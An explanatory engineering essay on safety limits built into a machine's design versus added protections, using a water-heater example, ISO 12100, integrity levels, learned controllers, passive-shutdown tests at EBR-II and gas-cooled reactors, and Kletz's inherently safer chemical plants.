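# Safety limits built into the design versus protections added to it in AI-controlled systems

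## Limits in the design and protections added to it

Engineers have two broad ways of keeping a machine from hurting people. They can build it to be incapable of serious harm, for example by giving it a weak motor or a light arm. Or they can build a machine that could do serious harm and add something that detects danger and intervenes, such as a saw guard that stops the blade when someone opens it, or a program that blocks a dangerous order. Most machines combine the two. Choosing the balance became harder when software took over decisions that operators and relays used to make, and harder again when some of that software was trained on data instead of following rules written by engineers.

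A *design limit* is a bound on harm that comes from a machine's physical properties, such as its mass, power, geometry or material, and that no command can exceed. An *added protection* is a device or function that engineers install to detect or contain a danger the design permits. Some added protections are *passive*. A spring-loaded relief valve, for example, opens when the pressure beneath it overcomes the spring, and needs no power supply, software or command. *Active* protection needs several parts to work in sequence, typically a sensor, some logic, and a switch or valve. *Procedure* consists of tasks people have to remember, such as testing the alarm every month.

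The preference for design limits owes much to process safety, where the British chemical engineer Trevor Kletz argued from the 1970s for removing hazards from plants instead of controlling them. The National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) uses the headings inherent, passive, active and procedural, taken from a 1996 publication of the Center for Chemical Process Safety. The "inherent" heading covers both eliminating a hazard and reducing it until people can tolerate its consequences.

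### The order of preference in ISO 12100

ISO 12100 is the basic international standard for machine safety, and committees that write standards for particular machines build on its vocabulary. It asks designers to reduce risk in three steps, in a fixed order:

1. Inherently safe design: eliminate the hazard, or reduce its risk through the features of the machine itself.
2. Safeguarding: where that is not practicable or not enough, fit guards and protective devices, along with extras such as emergency stops.
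3. Information for use: tell the user about whatever risk remains, through warnings, instructions and training requirements.

In the draft of the standard's second edition, ISO (2025) explains why design measures come before safeguarding and instructions. Measures built into the machine's own characteristics are likely to stay effective, whereas experience shows that even well-designed safeguarding can fail or be bypassed, and users may not follow instructions. Design is also the only step that can eliminate a hazard. Bypassing deserves as much attention as failure, and ISO tells designers to estimate how tempting it will be to bypass each measure, for example because it slows production or interferes with a task. Users have no comparable way to bypass the limited force of a motor that is too weak to crush a hand.

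Several of the measures under the first step are design limits in the strict sense. Designers can keep the force of a moving part too low to injure, or limit its mass or speed and hence its kinetic energy. They can also make the gap between two moving parts wide enough for a limb to fit safely or too narrow for one to enter. But inherently safe design also includes legible controls, reliable components and automatic loading, which make harm less likely without setting an upper limit on it. It also overlaps with safeguarding, since the draft lists torque limiters and breakage points both under inherently safe design and among the protective devices. A manufacturer's claim of "inherently safe design" therefore does not establish that a design limit exists.

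### A tank and two heaters

Consider a water tank that loses 50 watts for every degree by which it is warmer than a 20 °C room. Software switches an electric element on and off. If the element stays on for good, the temperature climbs until the loss equals the power P going in, and settles at

T = 20 + P/50.

With a 3 kW element, the water gets no hotter than 80 °C, even if the software crashes with the relay closed or keeps the element at full power for a week. For a 6 kW element the formula gives 140 °C, but water in a vented tank boils at about 100 °C. At that temperature the tank loses 4 kW, and the other 2 kW boils off about 3 kg of water an hour until the element runs dry. So the 6 kW tank needs a trip, meaning a sensor and a circuit that cut the current when the water gets too hot.

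The smaller heater has a price, and the user pays it in time. If C is the heat capacity of the water, a rise of ΔT degrees takes

t = (C/50) × ln[P / (P − 50 ΔT)].

Heating 100 litres from 20 to 60 °C takes about 57 minutes with a 6 kW element and two hours and 33 minutes with a 3 kW one. The gap widens near the limit. Reaching 75 °C takes just under an hour and a half with the 6 kW element and nearly six hours with the 3 kW one, which never quite reaches 80 °C. Someone who needs a full tank of hot water several times a day will buy the larger element and the trip, and that may well be the right decision.

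The limit also depends on conditions. If the mains voltage runs 10 per cent high, the element draws 3.63 kW and the water settles near 93 °C, still short of boiling. But the water can boil if the owner adds enough insulation to cut the tank's heat loss below 37.5 watts per degree, or if the room is above 40 °C. The limit also protects only against boiling, and water at 80 °C scalds. Every design limit covers a particular harm and rests on assumptions about the surroundings that somebody has to check.

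### The worst-case command

The distinction can be put more exactly. Write H for the set of command sequences that the hardware will carry out, and S for the subset that the software lets through. Let X be the set of states the machine can reach when it receives sequences from H, let d(x, u) be the harm that sequence u does starting from state x, and let L be the most harm that is tolerable. A design limit holds if

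d(x, u) ≤ L for every x in X and every u in H.

The inequality means that the most harmful command anyone could give the machine, in the worst state it can get into, must have a tolerable result. If the inequality holds for S but not for H, the machine's safety depends on whatever keeps the commands inside S.

Two details of the definition are easy to get wrong. First, the states must be those reachable under H, because faulty software can drive a machine into states that correct software never reaches. Suppose the software in the 3 kW tank also operates the drain valve. Then H contains the sequence "empty the tank, then heat", which leaves the element glowing in air. The equation for the settling temperature assumed a full tank, so opening a valve that has nothing to do with heating makes the limit fail. Second, H contains sequences of commands as well as single commands. A crane trolley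 can stay within its speed limit at every moment and still build up a dangerous swing if it moves in time with the load.

Software cannot override a passive protection such as a relief valve, but the valve can still corrode and stick, so it does not count towards meeting the design limit. The sensible practice is to run this test with every added protection removed, and then assess separately how reliable each one is.

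A limit stored in firmware, the software that a manufacturer loads into a device's own memory, does not pass the test. If firmware limits the 6 kW element to running half of the time, its average power is 3 kW and the water settles around 80 °C, as with the small heater. But the element, the relay and the wiring will still carry 6 kW continuously if commanded to. The firmware narrows S but leaves H unchanged, and a programming error, a corrupted parameter or a new software version can widen S again. ISO's rules on remote updates give the example of an update that changes the expected state of an interlock for automatic operation from locked to unlocked.

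The same limits apply to deliberate attacks. ISO holds that a cybersecurity breach introduces no new hazards and should count as a source of hazardous events. In the notation above, an intruder can enlarge S at most to H. What an attacker can do with a machine therefore depends first on its motors, valves and power supply, and then on its passwords.

Putting the firmware in read-only memory prevents updates and most tampering. It does not protect against a wrong number that the manufacturer stored there, or a failed clock that lengthens the heating half of the cycle.

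Standards Malaysia's *Safety of machinery* (2012), a national adoption identical to the 2010 edition of ISO 12100, places the design of control systems under inherently safe design, including the speed and range limits that a control system enforces. The document also suggests non-reprogrammable memory as a way to keep users from altering application software. The 2025 draft of ISO 12100 moves the whole subject of control systems to the clause on safeguarding. That agrees with the worst-case command test, under which a speed limit in code is an added protection. The change was not yet final in the summer of 2026. BSI's *BS EN ISO 12100 Safety of machinery* (2026) corresponds to a third draft and is dated 20 July, and DIN's *Safety of machinery* (2026), the German listing, shows a public enquiry running until 14 September.

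### Integrity levels

A limit in code can still be a very good protection, but it needs a reliability target. Engineers have a common scale for this in IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems. It sorts *safety functions*, which are functions whose failure would increase risk, into four safety integrity levels (SILs). Engineers measure a function that seldom has to act, like the trip on the tank, by its *probability of failure on demand* (PFD), the average chance that it fails when needed, and a function that works continuously or very often by its rate of dangerous failures per hour.

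| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Machine builders often use a parallel scale from ISO 13849-1, which runs from performance level (PL) a, the least demanding, to PL e. The scale uses dangerous failures per hour because a guard on a press may have to act many times in a shift.

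Suppose the tank's control software leaves the 6 kW element on by mistake once in ten years, and the trip has a PFD of 0.005, which is SIL 2. The water boils 0.1 × 0.005 = 0.0005 times a year, or once in 2,000 years. The average PFD of a single trip is about half the product of its hidden-fault rate and its test interval. If the trip develops hidden faults at a rate of 0.01 a year and the owner tests it every year, the PFD is 0.01 × 1 / 2 = 0.005. If the owner tests it only every five years, the PFD rises to 0.025, so the same trip is now a SIL 1 function and the expected interval between boilings drops to 400 years.

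This arithmetic covers parts that wear out or break at random. A software error, by contrast, is in the code from the first day and produces the same wrong result whenever the same circumstances recur. Engineers call such failures *systematic*. Because their rate is hard to establish, the standards mostly prescribe methods of specification, coding, review and testing, which get stricter at each higher level. ISO therefore asks that a programmable safety system have both a low probability of random hardware failures and a low likelihood of systematic ones. Neither requirement applies to the 3 kW heater for this hazard, because the heater has no trip and nothing the software does makes one necessary.

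### Why learned controllers sharpen the question

With enough patience, an engineer can read the code of conventional control software and list the commands that S contains. A *learned controller* gets its behaviour from training on data. For a large neural network, nobody can produce that list, because the rule that turns sensor readings into commands is spread over a great many numerical weights, and there are too many possible readings to try one by one.

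Testing gives only a weak bound on a controller's failure rate. If a controller runs for n hours without a dangerous failure, an engineer can use a standard statistical rule to claim with 95 per cent confidence that its dangerous failure rate is below about 3/n per hour. To support a claim of one dangerous failure in a million hours, the upper limit of SIL 2, the controller would have to run for three million hours, or about 340 years, without a dangerous failure. A thousand machines running in parallel could accumulate those hours in a little over four months. But retraining the controller restarts the count, and the test conditions have to match those of later use.

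That last proviso is the hard one, and Varshney (2016), in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, set out why. Kush Varshney, then a researcher at IBM, started from the way in which most learning systems arise. A training program picks the model h with the smallest average loss on m examples,

(1/m) × Σ L(h(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where L measures how far the prediction h(xᵢ) lies from the correct answer yᵢ. Statistical theory shows that, as m grows, this average approaches the expected loss over the whole distribution from which the examples came. For safety Varshney found three gaps in the guarantee. The examples may come from a different distribution than the cases the system later meets, and it may be impossible to know which distribution the examples did come from, which rules out the usual statistical corrections for a mismatch. Even if the distribution is right, some regions of it are so rare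 that the training set contains nothing from them, and there the output depends on the built-in leanings of the learning method. And a system that makes only a few consequential decisions does not live by averages, so its actual losses can be much worse than the expected ones.

For the tank, these gaps mean that the first factor in the risk calculation, how often the controller asks for something dangerous, is no longer known. A trip that looked adequate may no longer be. If a learned controller held the 6 kW element on every week instead of once in ten years, the tank would boil within days of the trip's first fault. At 0.01 faults a year, that would happen once a century, twenty times as often as before, with the same trip and the same yearly test. Engineers can put a simpler monitor between a learned controller and the machine, but the monitor is another added protection that can itself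 fail. Changing the controller does not affect the 3 kW heater's 80 °C ceiling.

### Inherently safe design in engineering theory and machine learning

In *Principles of engineering safety*, the philosophers Niklas Möller and Sven Ove Hansson (2008) collected 24 principles from the safety engineering literature and sorted them into four categories: inherently safe design, safety reserves, safe fail and procedural safeguards. They argued that decision theory's distinction between risk and uncertainty makes these methods easier to understand. Under risk, the outcome is open but its probabilities are known, while under uncertainty the probabilities are unknown or only partly known.

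Integrity levels deal with risk, since a PFD is an estimated probability. The worst-case command test depends only on what the hardware can do, so it needs no estimate of how likely the controller is to err. A design limit is therefore most useful when engineers know least about the controller, as with a newly trained network. It does not justify removing other protections. *Safe Design*, a 2006 essay by Hansson, draws a related lesson from the Titanic, that a better early barrier, such as a hull with watertight compartments, is no excuse for cutting back later ones, such as lifeboats. The small heater should still have a relief valve, if only because its owner might wrap it in insulation.

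Varshney adopted the four categories and looked for a counterpart to each in machine learning. His example of inherently safe design was an airship that doesn't use hydrogen, as opposed to one with added equipment to keep hydrogen from igniting. For machine learning, he proposed two such measures, using models that people can interpret and excluding input features that have no causal connection with the outcome. Someone who can interpret a model can find a quirk it learned from the training data and remove it before it does harm. He accepted that these measures might reduce accuracy on data resembling the training set, but thought the reduction in uncertainty was worth it.

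For safety reserves, like building a beam stronger than its load requires, he suggested training against the worst plausible mismatch between training data and use. For safe fail, he suggested the reject option, in which a model gives no answer and a person takes over. He warned that a model's confidence can mislead where there is no training data, which is a problem for any protection that relies on it. Models usually report low confidence near the boundary between two answers, but in a region with no training data the position of that boundary is a guess, so distance from it means little. He therefore recommended always sending rare cases to a person. For procedural safeguards, he suggested careful design of the user's tools, and code and data open to outside audit.

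Rather little of this is inherently safe design in the machine builder's sense. Varshney's main examples were medical diagnosis, loan approval and prison sentencing, where the system outputs a prediction and there is no motor to make smaller. An interpretable model lets engineers see S and perhaps correct it, which is a real gain, but it does not shrink H. If an interpretable controller ran the 6 kW heater, a sensor fault or a bad update could still boil the water. Varshney's proposal removes a hazard from the decision rule but does not address the machine's capacity for harm.

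*On the Safety of Machine Learning*, a longer paper from October 2016, kept the mapping but added that explaining a complex model after training does not count as inherently safe design, because the explanation is not the rule the model actually uses to make its predictions. In its general standard for machinery, ISO now lists "unintended self-evolving behaviour" of artificial intelligence among the reasons a machine may malfunction, alongside component failures and software errors. It also tells designers to consider limits on the use of AI, such as the kind of data used in training. The standard covers the causes in more detail in its clause on control systems, under safeguarding.

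## Reactors whose power falls without a control action

Unlike the 3 kW water heater, a nuclear reactor has no fixed maximum power. Its fuel holds enough energy for years, and a chain reaction can release that energy at almost any rate. In some designs, however, rising temperature slows the chain reaction, so the core settles at a new power much as the tank settled at a new temperature. Whether this effect amounts to a design limit depends on how strong it is and how far a controller can counteract it.

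### Reactivity and temperature feedback

Each fission of a uranium nucleus releases two or three neutrons, and the reaction keeps going if on average one of them causes another fission. The ratio k is the number of fissions in one generation divided by the number in the previous generation. Power holds steady when k is exactly 1. The *reactivity*, ρ = (k − 1)/k, measures how far k is from 1. Power rises when reactivity is positive and falls when it is negative. Control rods absorb neutrons, so withdrawing them adds reactivity. A *scram* is the rapid insertion of rods to shut the reactor down.

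Fewer than one in a hundred neutrons in a reactor emerge seconds or minutes after the fission that led to them. These delayed neutrons make the reactor controllable, because power changes slowly as long as the reaction depends on them. Physicists therefore measure reactivity in *dollars*, each divided into 100 cents. At one dollar, the prompt neutrons, which fission releases almost immediately, can sustain the reaction alone, and power can multiply within milliseconds.

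Heat changes reactivity in several ways. Hot fuel lengthens and a hot core spreads, so more neutrons escape. Hot uranium also captures more neutrons (the Doppler effect). In a fast reactor, which has no material to slow its neutrons, they travel about ten times farther between collisions, according to *Fast Reactor Safety* (Sofu, 2019), a training course that Argonne National Laboratory gave to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Small changes in shape therefore matter more and affect the whole core at once. Coolant expansion can raise or lower reactivity.

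### The EBR-II tests

Argonne's Experimental Breeder Reactor II (EBR-II), in Idaho, was a sodium-cooled fast reactor that produced 62.5 MW of heat, enough to generate about 20 MW of electricity. Its core and pumps sat in a large pool of liquid sodium inside a double-walled tank. The fuel was a metallic uranium alloy, whereas most power reactors use ceramic uranium oxide. On 3 April 1986, the operators cut off the reactor's cooling twice, each time while it was running at full power. Till noted in *The Integral Fast Reactor* that the Chernobyl accident followed 23 days later.

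The team had worked up to that day through 19 loss-of-flow tests, which began in May 1985 at one sixth of full power. *Results and Implications of the EBR-II Inherent Safety Demonstration Tests* (Planchon, Golden and colleagues, 1987) describes the last of them as a simulated station blackout. The operators cut the electricity to the primary and secondary coolant pumps and left a small auxiliary pump running on its battery. The main pumps coasted to a stop in about 95 seconds. Flow fell faster than power at first, so the sodium in the core heated up, the core expanded, and the fission power fell towards zero without a scram or operator action.

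The team had predicted that the hottest fuel cladding, the thin steel tube around each fuel pin, would peak at 802 °C, including an allowance for uncertainty. That was above the reactor's usual 715 °C limit for events of this kind, so before the test the engineers had set new limits that depended on time as well as temperature. They based these limits on furnace tests and on one fuel assembly that they ran hot in the reactor until its cladding failed. The sodium temperatures measured near the top of the core agreed well with the predictions, and the peaks stayed well below the limits set by fuel damage and sodium boiling. In another full-power test, electronic controls stretched the pumps' coastdown to 300 seconds to imitate heavier machinery, and the predicted cladding peak was only 672 °C.

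The second test of the day, the loss of heat sink, was milder. The operators stopped the secondary sodium loop, which carries heat from the pool to the steam plant, and kept the emergency coolers closed. The sodium entering the core warmed by about 42 °C, and by then the reactor had shut itself down. The temperature at the top of the core fell from the start, without peaking.

The automatic shutdown system was only partly bypassed during the tests, although accounts often say it was off. In the loss-of-flow tests, the engineers bypassed the scrams that would have responded to low flow and to the usual outlet temperature readings, and installed a special over-temperature scram in their place. In the heat-sink test, they left the normal scrams in service, and the power dropped so promptly that none of them acted. The special scram was needed because Planchon and colleagues calculated that feedback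 alone would not have kept temperatures within limits if the pumps had stopped abruptly at high power. The favourable result depended on the momentum of the pumps and their motor-generator sets, and on upgraded controllers that kept the two connected during the coastdown.

### The reactivity balance

In the late 1980s Argonne physicists summarised this behaviour in one equation, the *quasi-static reactivity balance*. Let P be the power and F the coolant flow, both as fractions of their normal values, ΔT the change in the temperature of the sodium entering the core, and ρ the reactivity added by moving the rods. When the core has settled,

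0 = ρ − a(P − 1) − b(P/F − 1) − cΔT.

The coefficients a, b and c are positive in a core with good feedback. The first, a, covers the effects that depend on the fuel's own temperature. The second, b, covers those that depend on how much the sodium heats up as it passes through the core, which is proportional to power divided by flow. The third, c, is the reactivity lost per degree of warming at the inlet. Operators can measure all three with small disturbances during normal running. *Trends Versus Reactor Size of Passive Reactivity Shutdown and Control Performance* (Wade and Fujita, 1989) showed that a reactor shuts down favourably after such accidents if the ratios between these quantities meet a few simple conditions.

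For EBR-II, a and b add up to 30 cents, the reactivity the core loses going from zero to full power. b accounts for at least 85 per cent of that, so b is about 25.5 cents and a about 4.5. The inlet coefficient c is 0.72 cents per degree Celsius. If the heat sink fails while the primary pumps keep running, the power can settle at zero only when cΔT = a + b, which requires the inlet temperature to rise by 30/0.72, or 42 °C. The reactor's inlet temperature did rise by about that much, and its power settled at zero.

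After a loss of flow, both P and F become small, but their ratio does not. Setting P to zero in the first feedback term leaves

P/F = 1 + a/b,

or about 1.18. The sodium then gains 18 per cent more heat on its way through the core than it normally does. In a typical sodium reactor, where Sofu gives the normal gain as about 150 °C, the outlet would end up about 26 °C hotter than usual. The balance describes only the settled state. It misses the peak in the first seconds or minutes, while the pumps are slowing, and for that engineers need a full simulation.

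### A controller that withdraws a rod

Suppose now that the cooling works and the controller pulls out a rod. With flow and inlet temperature unchanged, the balance gives

P = 1 + ρ/(a + b).

In a core like EBR-II's, a rod that adds 10 cents of reactivity raises power to 133 per cent of normal, and one that adds 30 cents raises it to 200 per cent. If the steam plant keeps removing only the normal amount of heat, the pool slowly warms and brings the power back down to 100 per cent. Each 1 °C of warming at the inlet removes 0.72 cents of reactivity, so the inlet must warm by 14 °C to offset the 10-cent rod.

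The equation also gives the designer a limit on the reactivity the controller can be allowed to add. If the fuel can tolerate a power of P_max, the limit is (a + b)(P_max − 1), which is 6 cents for a tolerance of 120 per cent. The controller can add only the reactivity that the inserted rods are holding down. The designer can keep that amount small by choosing a core that loses little reactivity as its fuel burns, because such a core needs less in reserve. Sofu points out that withdrawing a single rod therefore usually adds less reactivity in a metal-fuelled core of this type than in an oxide-fuelled one.

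A controller with access to the rods can usually do harm in other ways, and the worst-case command test has to include them. If it withdraws the 10-cent rod and then stops the pumps, the settled ratio P/F becomes 1 + (a + 10)/b, or 1.57. In a core with a normal sodium temperature gain of 150 °C, the outlet becomes 85 °C hotter than usual, compared with 26 °C if the controller only stops the pumps. Speeding up the secondary pumps can also do harm because it cools the sodium returning to the core. Ten degrees of cooling adds 7.2 cents of reactivity and raises power by 24 per cent without any rod moving. If ten such rods have separate motors and the software can run them all at once, the controller can add a full dollar of reactivity. A power supply too weak to drive two motors at once would keep the rods from moving together, even if the code allowed it.

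The most famous demonstration of a reactor shutting itself down took place at EBR-II. The team's analysis showed that a rod running out during a loss-of-flow test could easily overpower the feedback and overheat the core, and that the normal protection against such a runout would not have worked at low power and low flow. The special scram might have caught it, but the engineers chose to cut power to the rod drive motors for the demonstration. The motors then could not carry out a command to run a rod out, but the rods could still drop in a scram.

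Designers also face a conflict between the two kinds of accident. Doubling a + b to 60 cents would provide more feedback against a moving rod, halving the overshoot from the 10-cent rod to 17 per cent. But the inlet would then have to warm by 83 °C, twice as much as before, to shut the reactor down after a loss of heat sink.

### Rod speed

The balance assumes that temperatures keep pace with power. If reactivity arrives as a sudden step, power first jumps by a factor of

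1/(1 − ρ), with ρ in dollars,

before either the delayed neutrons or the temperatures have had time to change. The table compares that jump with the settled power for a core with a + b = 30 cents.

| Reactivity added | Power just after a sudden step | Power after settling |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cents | 111% | 133% |
| 30 cents | 143% | 200% |
| 50 cents | 200% | 267% |
| 80 cents | 500% | 367% |

For small reactivity steps, the initial jump in power stays below the value at which power later settles. Above 70 cents the jump exceeds that value, and at one dollar the formula gives no finite value. *Analysis of Reactivity Induced Accident for Control Rods Ejection with Loss of Cooling* (2013) applies such steps to a simple model of PRISM, a sodium-cooled reactor design, with temperature feedback included. A step of half a dollar doubled the power in under a millisecond, and 80 cents multiplied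 it by 4.6. A full dollar multiplied it by 84 in about six milliseconds. No motor-driven rod could respond in that time. Only the Doppler effect and the expansion of the fuel itself are quick enough to help, since the rest of the core has not yet warmed.

The rod drive keeps a controller away from the bottom of the table. A motor and gearbox that can add no more than 0.2 cents a second need nearly six minutes to add 70 cents, which gives the heat time to spread through the core. The rod could move much faster only if something other than the motor expelled it. Rod ejection is a standard accident to analyse in reactors with high-pressure coolant, but sodium reactors run their coolant at low pressure, and Sofu leaves it off the list of accidents that their designers have to consider. A designer who wants to bound the effect of the worst command has to limit both rod worth and drive speed, because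 a low rod worth limits how far the power can go and a slow drive keeps the settled value a fair guide to the peak.

Software can also limit reactivity, and engineers were using digital controllers for this when the EBR-II results were new. In *Nuclear Science and Engineering*, Bernard and colleagues (1988) described a method that restricts the net reactivity so that the controller can always level off the power at its target by reversing the rod's direction. Like any limit in code, this is an added protection. The method also conflicts with the slow drive, because a faster rod can cancel more reactivity in a given time but can also add it just as quickly.

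### Decay heat and the gas-cooled reactors

Feedback stops fission, but it has no effect on the radioactive decay of what fission has left behind. A standard approximation for this *decay heat*, as a fraction of the earlier power, is

0.066 × [t^(−0.2) − (t + T)^(−0.2)],

where T is how long the reactor ran and t the time since shutdown, both in seconds. A 200 MW core that has run for a year still produces about 13 MW one second after shutdown, 2.1 MW after an hour and 0.9 MW after a day. No command can turn that off, so the plant has to be able to lose the heat.

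In 2023, operators tested each of the two gas-cooled reactors at China's HTR-PM plant in Shidaowan, Shandong, by switching off the power supply while the reactor was running at 200 MW of thermal power. The reactors use fuel pebbles that withstand high temperatures, and helium carries the heat away. Switching off the power stopped the helium blowers and the feedwater pumps. The American Nuclear Society's *Chinese pebble-bed reactor passes “meltdown” test* reports that both reactors cooled down naturally, and that the researchers from Tsinghua University called this the first proof of inherent safety at commercial scale. However, GRS, a German reactor safety organisation, explains that the loss of power triggered a scram (an emergency shutdown), and that the aim was to confirm passive removal of decay heat. The tests therefore support the cooling design but provide little evidence about what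 happens if the control rods stay out.

A smaller reactor in Japan supplies that evidence. On 27 March 2024, the operators of the HTTR, a gas-cooled test reactor, stopped all its gas circulators while it was running at its full power of 30 MW. JAEA, the Japan Atomic Energy Agency, reports that the power fell to about zero and the reactor reached a stable state without the shutdown system. NEA's *Loss of forced coolant (LOFC) joint project extended to 2027*, on the international programme that included the test, reports that the reactor, with its reactivity controls disabled, went critical again before it settled. As the core cools, feedback restores the reactivity it removed when the core heated up. A reactor that has shut itself down this way therefore stays at low power until somebody inserts the rods, and it remains safe only as long as the heat can escape.

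The HTR-PM's method of cooling requires a large core. Power Magazine gives its power density as 3.2 MW per cubic metre, about a thirtieth of that in a commercial pressurised water reactor. A 200 MW core therefore takes up about 62 cubic metres, compared with roughly two at the water reactor's density. The larger core requires more steel and concrete, just as the small heater requires a longer wait.

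### Fuels and core sizes that weaken the limit

EBR-II's results do not apply to every sodium reactor. Its metal fuel conducts heat well and runs relatively cool. Oxide fuel conducts heat poorly and runs much hotter, so it cools more when the power falls and adds back a lot of reactivity. For oxide fuel, a is therefore large compared with b in the balance. If a were twice b, P/F would settle at 3 after a loss of flow, and the outlet of a core with a normal temperature rise of 150 °C would end up 300 °C hotter. Sofu puts the usual margin to sodium boiling at about 350 °C, which would leave only about 50 °C for the higher peak that occurs before the temperature settles.

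In a large core, fewer neutrons leak out, so thinner coolant can add reactivity instead of removing it. The American Nuclear Society's *Achieving passive safety in even large SFR cores* says that designers have struggled with this for decades, and describes a proposed device called Autonomous Reactivity Control that would supply the missing feedback. The device would be a sensible passive protection, but the core would fail the worst-case command test without it.

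Even favourable feedback can be hard to predict, because it depends on how hundreds of fuel assemblies bend and press against one another. In 1989 and 1990, four abrupt swings in the neutron signal at France's Phénix reactor triggered automatic shutdowns. After years of study, investigators concluded that the most likely cause was outward bending of the fuel assemblies. Operators should therefore measure the coefficients a, b and c again after each change of fuel, as the EBR-II team did before its final tests.

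### Passive categories and credit in safety analysis

The nuclear industry needed a vocabulary for these differences, and a 1988 meeting in Västerås, Sweden, led to the IAEA's *Safety Related Terms for Advanced Nuclear Plants* (1991). The International Atomic Energy Agency's scheme sorts passive features by how much has to happen for them to work:

- Category A has no moving parts, no moving fluid, no outside power and no signal. Fuel cladding is an example.
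- Category B allows a moving fluid, as in cooling by natural circulation.
- Category C also allows moving mechanical parts, such as a check valve or a spring-loaded relief valve.
- Category D allows a signal to start the action, after which stored energy or gravity completes it. A scram in which the rods fall under their own weight belongs here.

For software control, the important boundary is between categories C and D. A faulty program cannot prevent sodium from circulating by natural convection, but a program responsible for sending the signal that releases the rods might fail to send it. The categories do not rank reliability. Wikipedia's *Passive nuclear safety* quotes the IAEA's warning that "passivity is not synonymous with reliability or availability". The IAEA adds that active systems allow more precise control, which operators may want in an accident.

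Sofu's course describes where a safety analysis relies on inherent feedback. The ordinary control system handles normal operation and expected disturbances. For accidents that the plant must be designed to withstand, the analysis relies on safety-grade shutdown and decay heat removal systems, and uses either conservative assumptions or best estimates with an allowance for uncertainty. Feedback is counted on at the next layer, which covers accidents in which the shutdown system also fails, and the analysis there uses best estimates. Strong feedback can move core damage into the class of remaining risks that emergency planning covers, but in this scheme the designer must still provide the shutdown system.

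Planchon and colleagues suggested that inherent feedback could become the preferred protection against expected equipment failures, with active scrams as a much simpler backup. Their tests make that a reasonable proposal for a loss of cooling. The case is weaker for a controller that can move rods, because the feedback protects the core only up to a certain rod worth and speed, and EBR-II's engineers did not trust it against a rod runout during their tests. A designer who wants to rely on it must first show that the rods, pumps and coolant valves, in the worst combination the hardware allows, cannot add more reactivity than the core can cancel.

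## Chemical plants: flow restrictors, relief valves and automatic trips

Rising temperature slowed the chain reaction in EBR-II, but it generally speeds up the reaction in most chemical reactors. If the reaction produces heat faster than the cooling can remove it, the reaction runs away. Chemical engineers therefore look for design limits elsewhere, mainly in how much material the plant holds and how fast it can enter the vessel.

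### Flixborough and Kletz's techniques

On 1 June 1974, cyclohexane vapour escaped from a badly engineered bypass pipe at a chemical works at Flixborough in England and exploded. According to NSPE's *How to Make Process Plants Inherently Safer*, 28 people died, and the toll would have been much higher if it had not been a Saturday. Murphy and Ackroyd, in *Flixborough 50 Years On*, accept the bypass as the principal cause, but add that the consequences would have been much less severe if the plant had held less flammable liquid, kept it below its normal boiling point, or placed its control room further away.

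Trevor Kletz, then a safety adviser at the chemical company ICI, concentrated on the quantity. Kletz, in *Inherently Safer Plants*, explained that the process converted only a little of the cyclohexane on each pass, so most of it went round again and got "a series of 'free rides'". If 5 per cent reacts on each pass, an average molecule goes round 20 times, and the plant has to hold and heat everything in circulation. The usual response to such a hazard was to add interlocks, procedures and emergency plans. In a 1977 lecture entitled "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak", Kletz proposed asking first whether the plant needed the hazard. His main techniques were:

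- Intensification: use so little hazardous material that it hardly matters if all of it escapes. A long, thin tube can sometimes replace a large pot. In theory, 20,000 tonnes a year can pass through a pipe 5 cm wide, and the width also limits how fast the pipe can leak.
- Substitution: use a safer material. Silica gel purifies helium less efficiently than carbon does, but it can't burn.
- Attenuation: use the hazardous material in a less hazardous form, such as plastic pellets instead of a fine powder that can explode as dust.
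- Elimination: remove equipment or operations. A process that generates gas under pressure needs no compressor, and compressors often leak.
- Limitation of effects: change the reaction conditions or restrict the energy available.

One of Kletz's examples would pass the worst-case command test for overdosing. Waterworks can control the acidity of drinking water with sulphuric acid or carbon dioxide. A faulty controller can add far too much sulphuric acid, but excess carbon dioxide does not dissolve. He called this inherently safe control.

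The 1984 disaster at Bhopal in India, where methyl isocyanate escaped from a storage tank, made the industry take more notice of how much hazardous material it stored. The plant made and used the chemical as an intermediate, so storing it was convenient but not essential. Chemical Processing's *Fast Facts Podcast* compares the roughly hundred tons at risk in the tank with the few kilograms that a broken pipe could have released if the plant had used the chemical as it was made. Many companies cut their stocks of such intermediates within a year.

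### Intrinsically safe circuits

Kletz at first called his approach "intrinsically safer". Dennis Hendershot, a process safety specialist, recalled in the engineering magazine CEP (2012) that the word became "inherently" because electrical engineers already used "intrinsically safe" for something narrower. An *intrinsically safe circuit* carries too little energy to ignite the gas around it, even if a wire breaks or a component fails in one of the ways the standard specifies.

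A typical arrangement puts a barrier in the cable between the control room and the hazardous area. Zener diodes in the barrier cap the voltage, a resistor caps the current, and a fuse protects the diodes. With a cap of 28 volts and a resistor of 300 ohms, the current cannot exceed 28/300, or 93 milliamps, and the most power the circuit can deliver is

V²/4R = 28²/1,200 = 0.65 watts.

Designers also have to limit stored energy, because a capacitor can release its charge in a single spark. The energy is ½CV², so 50 nanofarads at 28 volts hold about 20 microjoules, roughly the minimum needed to ignite hydrogen in air. Methane needs about 280 microjoules, so the limit on capacitance at the same voltage would be about 14 times higher. A real design would stay well below both limits.

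These limits hold whatever signal the software sends down the cable, but they are too low for most machinery. A 1 kW pump motor needs about 1,500 times the power that this barrier can pass, so a sensor on a reactor can be intrinsically safe but the feed pump cannot. Engineers usually put such motors in a flameproof enclosure, which is strong enough to contain the explosion if gas ignites inside. The enclosure is a passive protection, but it works only if the fitter closes it properly after each repair.

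### Moving the risk elsewhere

The main objection to Kletz's approach is that removing one hazard can increase another, sometimes for different people. For example, a plant can buy ammonia as a 28 per cent solution in water instead of pure. Hendershot (2004), in *Inherently Safer Design*, reports that in one case this cut the distance a dangerous cloud could travel after a leak by a factor of up to ten. But 100 tonnes of ammonia then arrives as 357 tonnes of solution, which takes 18 tankers of 20 tonnes instead of five. Safety+Health's *Inherently Safer Design* describes the same problem of extra deliveries raising the risk for people who live along the route.

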